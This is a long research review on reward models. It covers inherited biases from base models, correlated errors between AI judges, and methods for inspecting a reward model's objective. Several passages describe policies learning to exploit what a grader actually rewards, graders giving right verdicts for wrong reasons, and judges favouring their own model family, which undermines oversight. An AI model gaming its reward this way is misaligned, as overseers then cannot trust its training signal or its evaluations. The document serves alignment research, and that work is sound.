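Questions with known answers let researchers partly separate what a reward model favors from what it knows. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on such questions and kept only those on which the model scored the right option highest. When they then added a wrong suggestion to the user's message, the models favored that suggestion in 24% to 63% of cases. Ignorance can't easily explain this, although a weak reward model will have scored the right option highest on some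 questions by luck.

Even this apparent preference depends on the base model. Skywork trained three of the five reward models, using the same recipe on different bases. The one built on an Alibaba Qwen model with 0.6 billion weights sided with the mistaken user in 43% of cases, and the one built on a Qwen model with 8 billion weights did so in 24%. Fein and colleagues also tried to delete the part of the models' internal state that tracks agreement with the user. They couldn't reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without reducing agreement with right ones or causing other damage.

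The filter works only when someone already has the correct answers. No one has them for a question such as how to comfort a grieving friend, so a surprising score could reflect either a mistaken belief about grief or a bad view of what friends owe each other.

### Better language models make better judges

Reward models trained on the same comparisons can perform differently depending on their base model, which would be unexpected if they held only an objective. Ahrabian and colleagues used the same data to turn 40 chat models, with between 0.5 and 10.3 billion weights, into reward models. The best base model in each size class beat the Llama model of that class by 3% to 14%. Accuracy as a reward model also correlated at 0.8 or more with scores on many general benchmarks unrelated to human preferences.

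Malik and colleagues trained 120 reward models and compared them by subject. The table gives the best result for each of three base models trained on the same combined set of comparisons. Each question has four candidate answers, so guessing scores 25%.

| Base model | Maths | Factuality | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 71.6 | 74.7 | 79.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 61.7 | 74.3 | 89.6 |
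| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 69.9 | 81.3 | 88.4 |

The small Qwen model beats a Llama model ten times its size in maths, which fits with Qwen's own strength in the subject. It comes last in safety, where the reward model has to judge when refusing a request is right. The reward models were trained on the same comparisons, so the base model must have affected which responses they rate highly as well as their knowledge.

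Size matters within a family too. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) reports how often Skywork's reward models on Qwen3 bases rank answers in the same order as a reference reward model. The rate rises from 64.7% with 0.6 billion weights to 72.0% with 8 billion. (Agreement with another reward model is a weaker standard than agreement with people.)

The base model's earlier fine-tuning also affects the reward model's score, but studies disagree about the effect of the later stages. Ahrabian and colleagues' reward model scored 72.9 points when built on the plain pretrained Llama 3.1 8B and 84.2 when built on a version that developers had fine-tuned on example answers. Scores fell to 81.6 with a version that had also undergone preference training, and to 80.2 with one that had then undergone reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues started from the same three fine-tuned versions but used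 far more comparisons and a harder test. They found no such drop, with scores of 68.2, 68.7 and 68.7.

Some newer reward models work through the problem before they judge. The model in *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) has no layer that outputs a single number. It reads a question and two answers, writes out its reasoning, and ends with a verdict. In *RM-R1* (2025), the model first writes a list of criteria if the prompt is ordinary conversation. If the prompt is a maths or programming problem, it solves the problem and compares the answers with its own solution. On average over three benchmarks, the RM-R1 models beat much larger ones by up to 4.9%.

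Leike and colleagues had hoped that a reward model could check behaviour without the skill to produce it. A judge that solves the problem before giving its verdict has that skill. It is also a policy, since the second stage of its training is reinforcement learning on whether its verdicts are correct. The reward model was meant to settle what the policy has learned to pursue, but the same question therefore arises about the judge.

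### Love and freedom

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) provides the most direct evidence that reward models inherit values as well as knowledge. Christian, Thompson and colleagues gave 54 prompts to ten leading open reward models, six built on Llama and four on Google's Gemma 2. Half the prompts were variations on "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and half asked for the worst thing. They then used a targeted version of exhaustive token search, ranking possible one-word answers by score.

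The words came from two lists compiled by psychologists. The Big Two list contains words for agency, which concerns achieving one's own goals ("freedom", "success", "ability"), and for communion, which concerns relationships with others ("love", "family", "friendship"). The Moral Foundations Dictionary covers authority, care, fairness, loyalty and sanctity.

When the prompt asked for the greatest thing, the Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based ones did, and the Gemma-based ones ranked communion words higher. When it asked for the worst thing, both differences reversed. The effect sizes were 0.40 to 0.43 (Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation), which researchers usually call small to medium. The Llama-based models favored agency only relative to the Gemma-based ones, and their ten highest-scoring tokens still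 included more communion words than agency words (3.67 and 2.33 on average). The Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words.

The results for the moral list were less clear. When the prompt asked for the greatest thing, Llama-based models ranked authority and fairness words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked care, loyalty and sanctity words higher. But for authority, loyalty and sanctity, the same models also ranked the words higher when the prompt asked for the worst thing. A reward model that ranks "authority" high as an answer to both questions may simply favour the word. The agency and communion differences reversed between the two prompts, which makes them much better evidence of something like a value.

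These ten reward models also differed in their training data and developers, so Christian and colleagues looked for the same difference in the language models themselves. They compared the probabilities that Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B assigned to 82 nouns from the Big Two list as answers to the same prompts. The difference appeared in both the instruction-tuned versions and the pretrained versions, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions.

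They also asked what reward would turn one of these language models into the other. Rearranging the formula for the best policy gives that reward as $\beta \log(q/p)$ plus a constant, where $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities that the first and second models give to an answer. The raw ratio can be huge for junk tokens that neither model would ever write, so they weighted it by the average probability:

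$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)\,(\log q - \log p)$$

To check the measure, they trained a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words such as "obedience" and "tradition", and the measure recovered all ten. They then applied it to the change from Gemma 2 2B to Llama 3.2 3B. "Freedom" scored highest of all the tokens in the shared vocabulary, a formatting mark scored lowest, and "Love" scored second lowest. They repeated the comparison for 21 pairs of Gemma and Llama models with up to 70 billion weights. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in every pair, and the gap generally grew with model size.

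### Whether more comparisons remove the difference

To rule out differences in training, Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from those two small instruction-tuned models. They held the method and settings fixed (LoRA, two passes through the data, the Bradley-Terry loss) and saved a copy every 1,000 steps. They used two separate collections of comparisons. Skywork's had about 77,000 pairs, and from Unified Feedback they drew sets of 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 pairs.

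With the Skywork data, the gap between the Gemma-based and Llama-based models was widest at the first saved copy and narrowed over the next few. The Gemma-based model raised its scores for agency words such as "choice", and the Llama-based one raised its scores for communion words such as "families". But the rankings settled about a third of the way through training, before the gap had closed. The number of comparisons mattered more than their source, and it took roughly 100,000 pairs to largely remove the gap.

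That number doesn't hold for other reward models. One built on Qwen 2.5 3B favoured communion even more strongly than the Gemma one, and it still differed from the Llama-based model after 106,000 pairs. Two reward models from another group still showed a striking gap after more than 630,000 pairs. Their developers had kept the original word-prediction layer and added a term to preserve the base model's ability to write, which may also have preserved the base model's leanings.

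This is limited evidence about real answers because the prompts are odd, the answers are one word long, and the controlled runs used small models. Christian and colleagues measured scores but did not train policies on them. A gap between two reward models also doesn't show which is closer to what people want. Still, nobody deliberately made one reward model prefer "freedom" and another prefer "love". Ordinary comparisons of chatbot answers probably have little bearing on that choice, so the base model's leanings determine the preference.

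### When the policy has the same base model

Developers often build the reward model and the policy from the same language model, so its leanings affect the trained policy through both. Suppose the reference policy answers "Freedom" with probability 0.6 and "Love" with probability 0.4. If the reward model has the same leaning and scores "Freedom" 0.5 higher, then with $\beta=1$ the formula for the best policy gives "Freedom" a probability of 0.71. If the reward model instead scored "Love" 0.5 higher, that probability would be 0.48. The KL penalty doesn't correct the shared leaning, because it pulls the policy towards a reference model that also has it.

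Shared ignorance is a more serious problem for anyone who relies on the reward model as a check. Suppose the policy answers 10 questions in 100 incorrectly, and the reward model misjudges 10% of answers. If their mistakes are independent, the reward model will approve about one of the ten wrong answers. If both lack the same knowledge, it could approve all ten, and training would then reinforce them.

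Language models tend to make the same mistakes as one another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time for random picks. Among 349 models on a second leaderboard, sharing an architecture raised this rate by 7.6 percentage points and sharing a developer raised it by 6.6. When both were wrong, more accurate models were more likely to pick the same wrong option, even if they shared neither architecture nor developer.

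Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine language models mark the answers of 39 others without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after controlling for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked a small Qwen model as 71% correct and a large Llama model as 67% correct, although the Llama model had scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test, 51% to 41%.

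More recent judges also favour answers from their own model family, though not always strongly. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) found this bias in most of the judges it tested, by comparing them with human labels and with unrelated judges. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, found that Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 were modestly lenient towards their own families, but not enough to change the overall ranking.

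All of these judges give verdicts in words, so the results apply only indirectly to reward models that output a number. Fein and colleagues measured whether the scores from such reward models rise when an answer is more typical of one language model than of others. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value and reached 0.2 to 0.4 for particular models. Some were negative, so reward models don't simply favour answers typical of related language models. A policy could still gain or lose reward through its style alone.

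Using a different base model for the reward model, which seems the obvious remedy, can make it less effective at training the policy. Malik and colleagues used each of 17 reward models to train the same policy, a version of Llama 3.1 8B that the Allen Institute for AI had fine-tuned. Reward models built from the policy's own lineage mostly brought it to about the level of a good existing method, even when their benchmark scores were mediocre. Reward models built on Meta's fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B scored higher on the benchmark but often failed to improve the policy at all, even though both lineages descend from the same pretrained model. One possible reason is that in training a reward model scores only the policy's own answers, and *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns that accuracy on other models' answers can be a misleading guide to accuracy on the policy's.

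### Why developers want the inheritance

A defender of the separation argument can reply that a reward model without inherited knowledge would be useless. Each label records which of two answers won, which is at most one bit, so the labels on Skywork's 77,000 pairs contain less than 10 kilobytes. That is too little to teach a network English, geometry and the capital of Australia, but it can be enough to teach a network that already represents truth, politeness and relevance how much each should count. This is why a reward model can judge answers on subjects that no annotator saw.

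On this view, the knowledge in a reward model is like the thermometer in a thermostat. The thermostat needs a thermometer to tell whether the room is at 20 degrees, but the target is still separate from the heater. The comparison seems right but incomplete. The knowledge that caused trouble when the dynamics changed was knowledge of a route, fixed into the reward in advance, whereas a reward model given the new manual uses its knowledge to recognise a good outcome. But a thermometer can be wrong, and someone who sees only the heater switching on can't tell a faulty thermometer from a target that is set too high. The love and freedom results are also harder to fit into the comparison, because there the base model supplied part of the target.

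A better defense of a separate reward model is that developers can rebuild it on a different base model, using the same comparisons, and look at where the two sets of scores disagree. Christian and colleagues did this and found a leaning that nobody would have noticed in either reward model alone. The drawback that Malik and colleagues found needn't prevent this kind of check. In their tests, reward models from other model lines still worked well for picking the best of 16 finished answers. A developer could train the policy with a reward model from its own line and audit the results with one from another line.

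How much such an audit can catch depends on how different the base models are. Goel and colleagues found that language models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, so changing the base may help less over time. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) notes that a panel of judges can't by itself rank errors that all of them endorse. If every base model has learned the same false information about what a command does, the reward models built on them will all score the wrong command highly, and someone will have to run it to discover the error.

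## How far a reward model can be inspected

Running a command checks one answer at a time. Claim (b), that people can read the objective in the reward model itself, is more ambitious. If they can, developers could find a bad objective before they train a policy on it.

### Why a reward model should be easier to inspect

A policy that writes text is awkward to inspect because it gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary at each step, and an answer takes hundreds of steps. A reward model reads a finished text and returns one number. Nadaf (2026) argues in *reward-lens* that this makes reward models easier to analyse than policies in several ways. There is only one output to explain, and the final layer's weights $w$ fix in advance which direction in the internal state affects the score. The comparisons used in training also provide ready-made contrasts, which are useful because only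 differences between scores for the same prompt are meaningful.

An inspector can use a reward model to score any text without waiting for a policy to write it. To find out how an apology affects the score, the inspector can write one answer with an apology and one without, and compare their scores. A policy's probabilities are harder to use this way, since they also depend on how common the wording is.

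Michaud, Gleave and Russell ran an early test of reward inspection on simple agents in 2020. Most such work on language models is from 2025 and 2026.

### Scoring every one-token answer

The most direct way to find out what a reward model favours is to score every possible answer. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) did this for single-token answers in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*. They asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, as in the later work on love and freedom, then scored every token in the vocabulary as the answer and sorted the results. This exhaustive token search covers about 256,000 tokens for a reward model built on Gemma 2 and about 128,000 for one built on Llama 3. They ran it on ten open reward models with 2 to 27 billion weights. Nine were in the top twenty of a public leaderboard in January 2025, and the tenth was the best model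 with 2 billion weights.

Even two reward models from the same developer, one built on Gemma 2 2B and the other on Llama 3.2 3B, scored tokens differently. The Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to forms of "love", followed by words such as "wonder" and "hope", and its lowest to slurs and words for violence. The Llama-based model scored "freedom" highest, consistent with the leaning that reward models inherit from Llama, and most of its lowest-scoring tokens were fragments of computer code. Christian and colleagues suggest that training against harmful answers affected the first model more, while training for helpful answers affected the second more.

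The search also exposed a bias that a shorter list of test words might have missed. The Llama-based model gave "homosexuals" its second-lowest score, above only a piece of code, and the Gemma-based model had "blacks" among its lowest-scoring tokens. Almost any token is a bad answer to the question and would score low, but these words scored below thousands of meaningless tokens. According to Christian and colleagues, this is probably because words for minority groups appear disproportionately often in the rejected answers of the training data. A reward model can then learn to penalize the words themselves as well as the abuse in those answers.

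The researchers checked the reward models' rankings against those from EloEverything, a website where people choose which of two things they rank higher. Its 12,515 users had made about 1.8 million choices among some 7,500 items. "Black people" came about 200th in the users' ranking and about 6,600th in the average ranking of the reward models. The users aren't a representative sample, and they saw pictures that the reward models did not, but the difference is very large.

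On the same items, the average rank correlation (Kendall's $\tau$) was 0.55 between two reward models and 0.29 between a reward model and the users. Ignoring ties, two reward models put about 78 in 100 pairs of items in the same order, and a reward model and the users about 65. Five of the models ranked "Unconditional love" first, another ranked "Sports bra" first, and another the book title "Gödel, Escher, Bach". If someone infers an objective from one of these models, another model trained for much the same purpose does not share it.

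The sorted list alone doesn't show what the reward model values, because a token's score also depends on the question in the prompt. If the model had a single ranking of good and bad things, asking for the worst thing instead of the best would reverse the list. When Christian and colleagues tried this, many tokens scored badly on both questions, and a few, including "depends" and "impossible", scored well on both. Nine of the ten models separated positive words from one another more sharply than negative ones when the prompt asked for the best thing, and five separated negative words more sharply when it asked for the worst. The scores seem to measure how well a word answers a particular question, so an inspector has to infer the model's values from many questions.

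Common words also tended to score higher. After Christian and colleagues controlled for how positive or negative the words were, this still held for five of the ten models on the "greatest" prompt and eight on the "worst" prompt. They suspect the effect carries over from the base model, which has learned how often words occur. So a reward model's scores, like a policy's probabilities, partly reflect how common the wording is.

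The main limit of the method is the length of the answers. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about 16 billion two-token answers and about 2,000 trillion three-token answers, which is too many to score. Christian and colleagues instead used an algorithm that starts with a short string and repeatedly swaps tokens, guided by the gradient of the score. For the Gemma-based model, "LOVE" alone scored 4.56 on the "greatest" prompt. The algorithm found that "\*\* LOVE \*\*", with the asterisks that mark bold type, scored 9.05, an increase that the one-token search could not have revealed. For longer answers the algorithm produced ungrammatical strings that scored even higher, but it was not guaranteed to find the highest-scoring ones.

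A bias towards certain words can matter in practice, as OpenAI's audit of a reward that favoured creature words showed. But policies mostly write paragraphs, and a ranking of single words reveals little about how a reward model scores a correct explanation relative to a polite one.

### Tracing a score through the network

Another approach is to take a single score and work out where in the network it came from. In a language model, the internal state at a token is a running total. It starts as a list of numbers $e$ that stands for the token itself, and each layer then adds two things. The attention part adds $a_\ell$, which brings in information from other tokens, and the MLP part (a small network that works on one position at a time) adds $m_\ell$. The score is a weighted sum of the final total, so it splits into one share for each addition:

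$$r(x,y) = w^\top e + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \left( w^\top a_\ell + w^\top m_\ell \right) + b$$

Here $L$ is the number of layers and $b$ is a constant. Nadaf treats the rescaling step before the final layer as part of $w$. A network with 32 layers has 64 such components, and their shares, together with those of $e$ and $b$, add up to the score. Computing these shares is called attribution.

Nadaf wrote software that does this for any open reward model and tried it on two built on 8-billion-parameter Llama models, one from Skywork and one called ArmoRM. In both, the last MLP component was among the ten largest contributors for at least 192 of 200 comparisons in every category tested. In Skywork's model, the gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers reached half its final size only about nine tenths of the way through the network.

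Attribution records only what each component added to the score, which might have come out the same without that component. It therefore can't establish that the last few layers determine which answer is better. Patching tests whether the score depends on a component. The researcher runs the network on the preferred answer but replaces one component's output with what that component produced for the rejected answer, and measures how much the score changes. A large change means the score depended on that component.

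The two methods gave very different results. For one comparison about helpfulness in Skywork's model, the last three MLP components had the largest shares, at 5.60, 1.90 and 0.91, but patching them had almost no effect. Patching the first MLP component had the largest effect, at 30.31, followed by the second, at 11.53. Nadaf also computed the rank correlation between the sizes of the shares and the patching effects across all 64 components. This correlation is 1 if both methods put the components in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. It averaged −0.256 for Skywork's model and −0.027 for ArmoRM.

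These averages rest on very little data. Nadaf ran the faster measurements on about 695 comparisons per model, but patching all 64 components takes about half an hour per comparison, against ten seconds for attribution, so the correlations come from three comparisons per model. They range from −0.445 to +0.125, and the paper is a single-author preprint. The six cases show that attribution can be badly wrong about which parts of the network a score depends on, but they are too few to show that attribution and patching are negatively correlated in general.

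Nadaf's explanation is that other components can make up for a change to a late component, but nothing can make up for damage to the first layers, where the network takes in the words. However, the 30-point change from patching is several times the average gap between two answers in the helpfulness category, which was 6.4 points, so the swap may have put the network into a state that no real text would produce. Nadaf also mentions this risk of patching.

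Even if the methods agreed, they would show where in the model a score comes from, but not why. A developer who learns that the last MLP component contributed 5.6 points still doesn't know whether the answer earned them by being correct or by being long. To get closer to the reasons, Nadaf looked for directions in the internal state that correspond to concepts. The software compares the states for texts that show a concept with the states for texts that don't, and takes the difference. Adding this difference to the state then shows whether the concept raises the score. In Skywork's model, adding the direction for confidence raised the score, and adding the direction for hedging raised it by nearly as much. An inspector who tested only one of them would have missed this apparent contradiction. Perhaps both directions also contain something else that the model rewards, such as fluent writing,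 in which case their names are misleading.

### Splitting a score into named parts

A developer can also build the reward model so that its parts have names from the start. ArmoRM predicts 19 separate scores for qualities such as honesty and safety. A second part of the network, called a gate, reads the prompt and decides how much each quality should count. The total has the form

$$r(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{19} g_k(x) \, r_k(x,y)$$

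where $r_k$ is the score for quality $k$ and $g_k$ is the weight the gate gives it. An inspector can see, for example, that an answer lost points for safety and that safety counted heavily for this prompt.

This is an improvement on a single number, but the inspector still can't see why the safety score was low. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) object in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* that each of the separate scores is as opaque as the single score it replaces. Such models also need people to rate answers on every quality, which costs more than asking which of two answers is better, and annotators differ more in how they use such scales. The gate also changes the weights with the prompt, so there is no fixed measure of how much safety matters compared with honesty. Nadaf had to use the plain average of the 19 directions to analyse ArmoRM.

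Zhang and colleagues propose finding the named parts inside the network instead. They use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rewrite an internal state as a combination of a few items, called features, from a very long list. Because only a few features are active for any text, researchers hope that each will correspond to one recognizable idea.

Their reward model, SARM, is built in two stages. They first train a sparse autoencoder on the states halfway through a Llama 3 model, using ordinary web text. Then they discard the second half of the language model, attach the autoencoder's features to a new final layer, and train on comparisons in the usual way. The score is

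$$r(x,y) = \sum_i z_i \, w_i$$

where $z_i$ is how strongly feature $i$ is active at the end of the answer and $w_i$ is its weight. In the version built on the 8-billion-weight Llama model, there are 65,536 features, and at most 192 are active at once. To name the features, Zhang and colleagues collected passages that activated each one and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, describe what the passages had in common. One feature with a positive weight received the name "Calculations and programming", and one with a negative weight "Harmful actions and advice".

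The names have some predictive value. When Zhang and colleagues multiplied the weight of the feature most closely tied to safe answers, the scores of good answers to safety prompts went up and other scores hardly changed. The design didn't seem to reduce accuracy. SARM scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8 for Skywork's reward model, whose Llama base was the same size as SARM's before the cut.

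A feature's name can be narrower or more flattering than the feature itself. One feature that raises the score is called "Ethical considerations". The passages that activate it include advice never to ask for sensitive information by email, which fits the name. They also include "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask", which is a polite way to end an answer. A developer who saw this feature contribute to a high score could think the reward model was rewarding ethics when it was partly rewarding a stock phrase.

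SARM is a new kind of reward model, so it doesn't explain the ones that developers already have. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, applied a sparse autoencoder to ordinary reward models, which they had trained on about 102,000 comparisons about safety. The autoencoder had 16,384 features. For each feature, they added up its activity over all the chosen answers, $h_i^+$, and over all the rejected ones, $h_i^-$, and computed

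$$s_i = \frac{h_i^+ - h_i^-}{h_i^+ + h_i^- + C}$$

The constant $C$ keeps rarely active features from getting extreme values. GPT-4o then rated the features with the largest differences for relevance to safety, and 32 that got the top rating were kept. On a separate sample of 500 features, GPT-4o and human raters gave the same rating more than 80% of the time.

Shi and colleagues tested these features by using them to sabotage the training data. They ranked the comparisons by how strongly the 32 features separated the chosen answer from the rejected one, reversed the labels at the top of the list, and trained a new reward model. Reversing 0.5% of the labels, about 500 comparisons, lowered its accuracy on safety questions from 92.3% to 83.1%, while accuracy on ordinary conversation stayed at about 89%. Reversing the same number at random did no damage. The features therefore do pick out comparisons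 that teach the model specifically about safety. They also multiplied one feature's activity by five, which raised the scores of chosen answers by an average of 1.04 in 20 safety comparisons and 0.02 in 20 ordinary ones.

Here too, an inspector can infer a feature's topic from its name more reliably than its direction. GPT-4o described the top-ranked feature as capturing content that engages in or promotes harm, yet the feature was more active in the chosen answers than in the rejected ones. It may respond to refusals that mention the harmful request. Another feature, described as emphasizing respect and the avoidance of harm, was more active in rejected answers. One of its examples is a request for tips on the backstab, a move in the video game *Dark Souls*. The annotators preferred the answer with the tips to one that refused because the move was "not a safe or positive activity". If this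 example is typical, the feature partly tracks needless refusals, which its name doesn't suggest.

In both studies, most of the network remains unexplained. Shi and colleagues named 32 of 16,384 features. In SARM, the final sum is transparent, but about four billion weights below it determine when a feature becomes active. A feature that means "correct calculation" would be part of an objective. To activate it at the right moments, the network has to distinguish correct calculations from incorrect ones, and the sum doesn't show how it does that or when it makes mistakes.

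### Objectives written in words

An objective is easiest to inspect when someone has written it down. A developer can write a rubric that lists what a good answer should do, or a general principle such as "prefer the answer that is more honest about its uncertainty". A language model then judges answers against this text, usually giving reasons. In *Sailing by the Stars*, a survey of learning from rewards, Wu (2025) calls graders that write critiques "generative reward models" and describes their critiques as more expressive and interpretable than bare scores.

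Anyone can read a rubric, argue about it and change a line, so it is closer than any learned score to the short list of driving rules that Ng and Russell had in mind. But the policy trains on the grader's scores, which depend on how the grader applies the rubric. If the rubric awards a point for empathy, but the grader gives that point to any answer with a tidy list of suggestions, the policy is in effect trained to write tidy lists.

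Two studies from 2026 tested whether graders reach the right verdict for the right reasons. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) began with comparisons for which experts had written out their reasons, and had GPT-5 break these reasons into separate points. Each of 19 language models then judged the same comparisons and listed its own reasons, and another model counted how many of the experts' points appeared in the list. Each listed reason could match only one expert point, so that a vague reason couldn't match them all.

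In one comparison, a user asks for advertisements for a game called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. The experts preferred the second of two answers. They noted that the first omits the game's name, exceeds 100 characters and uses hashtags, and they marked the second down for leaving out the idea of playing in advance. OpenAI's models o3 and o3-mini also picked the second answer, but o3's reasons covered three of the experts' four points, while o3-mini's covered none. Instead, o3-mini cited, among other things, the answer's emoji and its heading, which claimed that the ads were under 100 characters.

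Over the whole test, o3 and o3-mini were about equally accurate, but o3-mini recovered almost 50% fewer of the experts' points. Even the best models recovered only about 40% of those points. Wang and colleagues call right verdicts with wrong reasons "deceptive alignment". Elsewhere in AI safety, that term refers to a system behaving well in training so that it can pursue other goals later. This test provides no evidence about that behavior.

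In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) also trained policies with the graders. They compared Qwen3-14B, a general language model, with RRM-32B, a specialized grader that reasons before giving its verdict. On three test sets, they measured how often each grader picked the right answer, and how often a right pick came with reasons that missed the real difference between the answers.

| Test set | Right picks, Qwen3-14B | Right picks, RRM-32B | Unsound reasons, Qwen3-14B | Unsound reasons, RRM-32B |
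|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% | 40.0% | 59.0% |
| RewardBench 2 | 87.9% | 88.5% | 20.1% | 36.7% |
| PPE-Preference | 65.2% | 65.1% | 36.9% | 62.4% |

The last two columns show the share of correct picks. Accuracy alone gives no basis for choosing between the two graders. Lai and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-weight policy with each one, and the reward rose steadily in both runs. But the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests of general ability, science, programming and following instructions, while the average score of the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

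Their explanation is that a policy learns to exploit whatever the grader actually responds to. Their example is a user who froze during a presentation and two possible replies. One is sympathetic and happens to contain a bulleted list, and the other is cold. A grader that picks the first because of its bullets chooses the better answer in this case, but a policy trained on many such verdicts could learn to write bullets without the sympathy.

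This is good evidence that reading a grader's reasons can be useful, but it comes from only two graders, which also differ in size and training. Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote or assembled the reference reasons and also judged whether other reasons matched them. When Gemini took the test, it had by far the lowest rates of unsound reasons, between 1.6% and 5.6%, as one would expect when a model is marked against its own reasoning. Lai and colleagues did check its judgements against those of human annotators.

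Training graders on verdicts alone seems to make their reasons worse. When Lai and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B this way, its accuracy on HelpSteer3 rose from 74.1% to 75.5%, but so did its rate of unsound reasons, from 40.0% to 46.9%. Rewarding it only when both the verdict and the reasons were right brought that rate down to 29.2%. Wang and colleagues saw a similar decline in the quality of reasons under training on verdicts and reversed it in a similar way.

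Both tests measure whether a grader's stated reasons match those of people or of a reference model, but even a high score wouldn't show that the stated reasons produced the verdict. A grader trained to give reasons that people approve of could learn to write them while its verdicts still depended on the bullet points. To find out, someone would have to remove the bullet points, leave the sympathy, and see whether the verdict changed. That is an ordinary test of a reward model's scores, and it works just as well on a model that gives no reasons.

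### Predicting the trained policy

The decisive question for safety is whether people can predict the trained policy's behaviour better by inspecting the reward model than by inspecting the policy itself. To test this fairly, researchers could give one team the reward model and another the trained policy, ask both to predict the policy's behaviour on new prompts, and compare the accuracy of their predictions. None of these studies reports such a test.

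Christian and colleagues made a small comparison between reward models and fine-tuned language models. When they looked at the probabilities the language models gave to possible answers to the "greatest thing" prompt, they found mostly common openings such as "The" and "A". The reward models' rankings were far easier to interpret, but that doesn't mean they predict better. The researchers also note that other prompts might have produced more comparable answers from the language models.

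The experiment by Lai and colleagues comes closer, since unsound reasons in the grader were accompanied by a collapse in the policy. But they also tested the policy at intervals during training, and those tests showed the collapse directly. Inspecting the grader, however, could have given a warning before training began. That would matter a great deal if the training run were expensive or the policy dangerous, even if inspecting the policy were more accurate.

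Nadaf proposes, but hasn't run, an experiment that would test such warnings. A developer would leave one quality out of the checks on a reward model, use the software to predict which quality a policy will neglect, and then train the policy to see whether the prediction is correct. Nadaf also asserts that a policy inherits a reward model's wrong preferences "exactly, often amplified", which would make the reward model the best place to look. This is claim (c), which the paper doesn't test. Outsiders also can't use these tools on the reward models of the leading AI companies, which keep the weights private. Some developers train on comparisons without building a reward model, so anyone who wants to read the objective has to recover it from the policy.

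## Recovering an objective when there is no reward model

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, is a good test case for the separation argument because it keeps the mathematics of the usual pipeline and removes only the separate reward model. If an inspector can recover the same objective from the policy, then storing it separately adds no information.

### The reward implicit in a policy

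DPO uses the formula for the best policy under the KL penalty in reverse. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry model. Rafailov and colleagues could therefore put the remaining term into the usual loss for reward models:

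$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Minimizing this loss trains the policy directly on the comparisons. Each step pushes the winning answer's probability up and the losing answer's down, and it pushes harder on pairs the policy currently ranks in the wrong order. The quantity $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ is the policy's implicit reward. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, every reward function has an equivalent of this form, so the method doesn't rule out any objective in principle.

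Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, and training raises the probability of one answer from 0.02 to 0.06 and lowers that of another from 0.04 to 0.03. The implicit reward is $0.1 \times \log 3$, or about 0.11, for the first answer and $0.1 \times \log 0.75$, or about −0.03, for the second. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this gap of about 0.14 means that about 53 people in 100 would prefer the first answer.

This calculation requires both policies. If the second answer had fallen from 0.10 to 0.075, its implicit reward would be the same, but the trained policy would still give it a higher probability than the first. Someone who looked only at the trained policy would get the order wrong. This mistake can happen in practice because developers don't always release the reference model. *Reward Auditor* (2025) describes the usual workaround of setting the reference probability to 1 and scoring answers by the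 trained policy alone. The scores then also reflect how common the wording is.

The implicit reward also leaves out any preferences the policy had before this phase. If the reference policy answers "Freedom" with probability 0.6 and "Love" with probability 0.4, and training changes neither probability, both answers have an implicit reward of 0, even though the policy is still more likely to answer "Freedom".

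### Reading a reward off a Q-function

For a system that takes many steps, an inspector can attempt the same inversion with a Q-function. *IQ-Learn*, by Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), learns from an expert's demonstrations and trains a single "soft" Q-function, from which it derives both a policy and a reward. The policy chooses actions with probability proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)}$, and the value of a state is $V(s) = \log \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}$. Subtracting the discounted value of the next state from the Q-function leaves the reward:

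$$r(s,a,s') = Q(s,a) - \gamma V(s')$$

In the left-right example, the Q-function at A is 1 for left and 0 for right, so the soft policy goes left with probability 0.73. Subtracting the value of the next state (1 for the goal and 0 for the dead end) from each Q-value gives a reward of $1 - 1 = 0$ for left and $0 - 0 = 0$ for right. Both are correct, since only the goal carries reward.

If the two actions then swap destinations, the same subtraction gives $1 - 0 = 1$ for left and $0 - 1 = -1$ for right. The inspector now wrongly infers a reward for the action "left" itself. The Q-function was computed for the old environment, so subtracting the values of the new destinations removes the wrong amount. To recover the reward correctly, the inspector has to know where each action led when the system learned the Q-function. The inspector could read a stored reward on states without knowing this.

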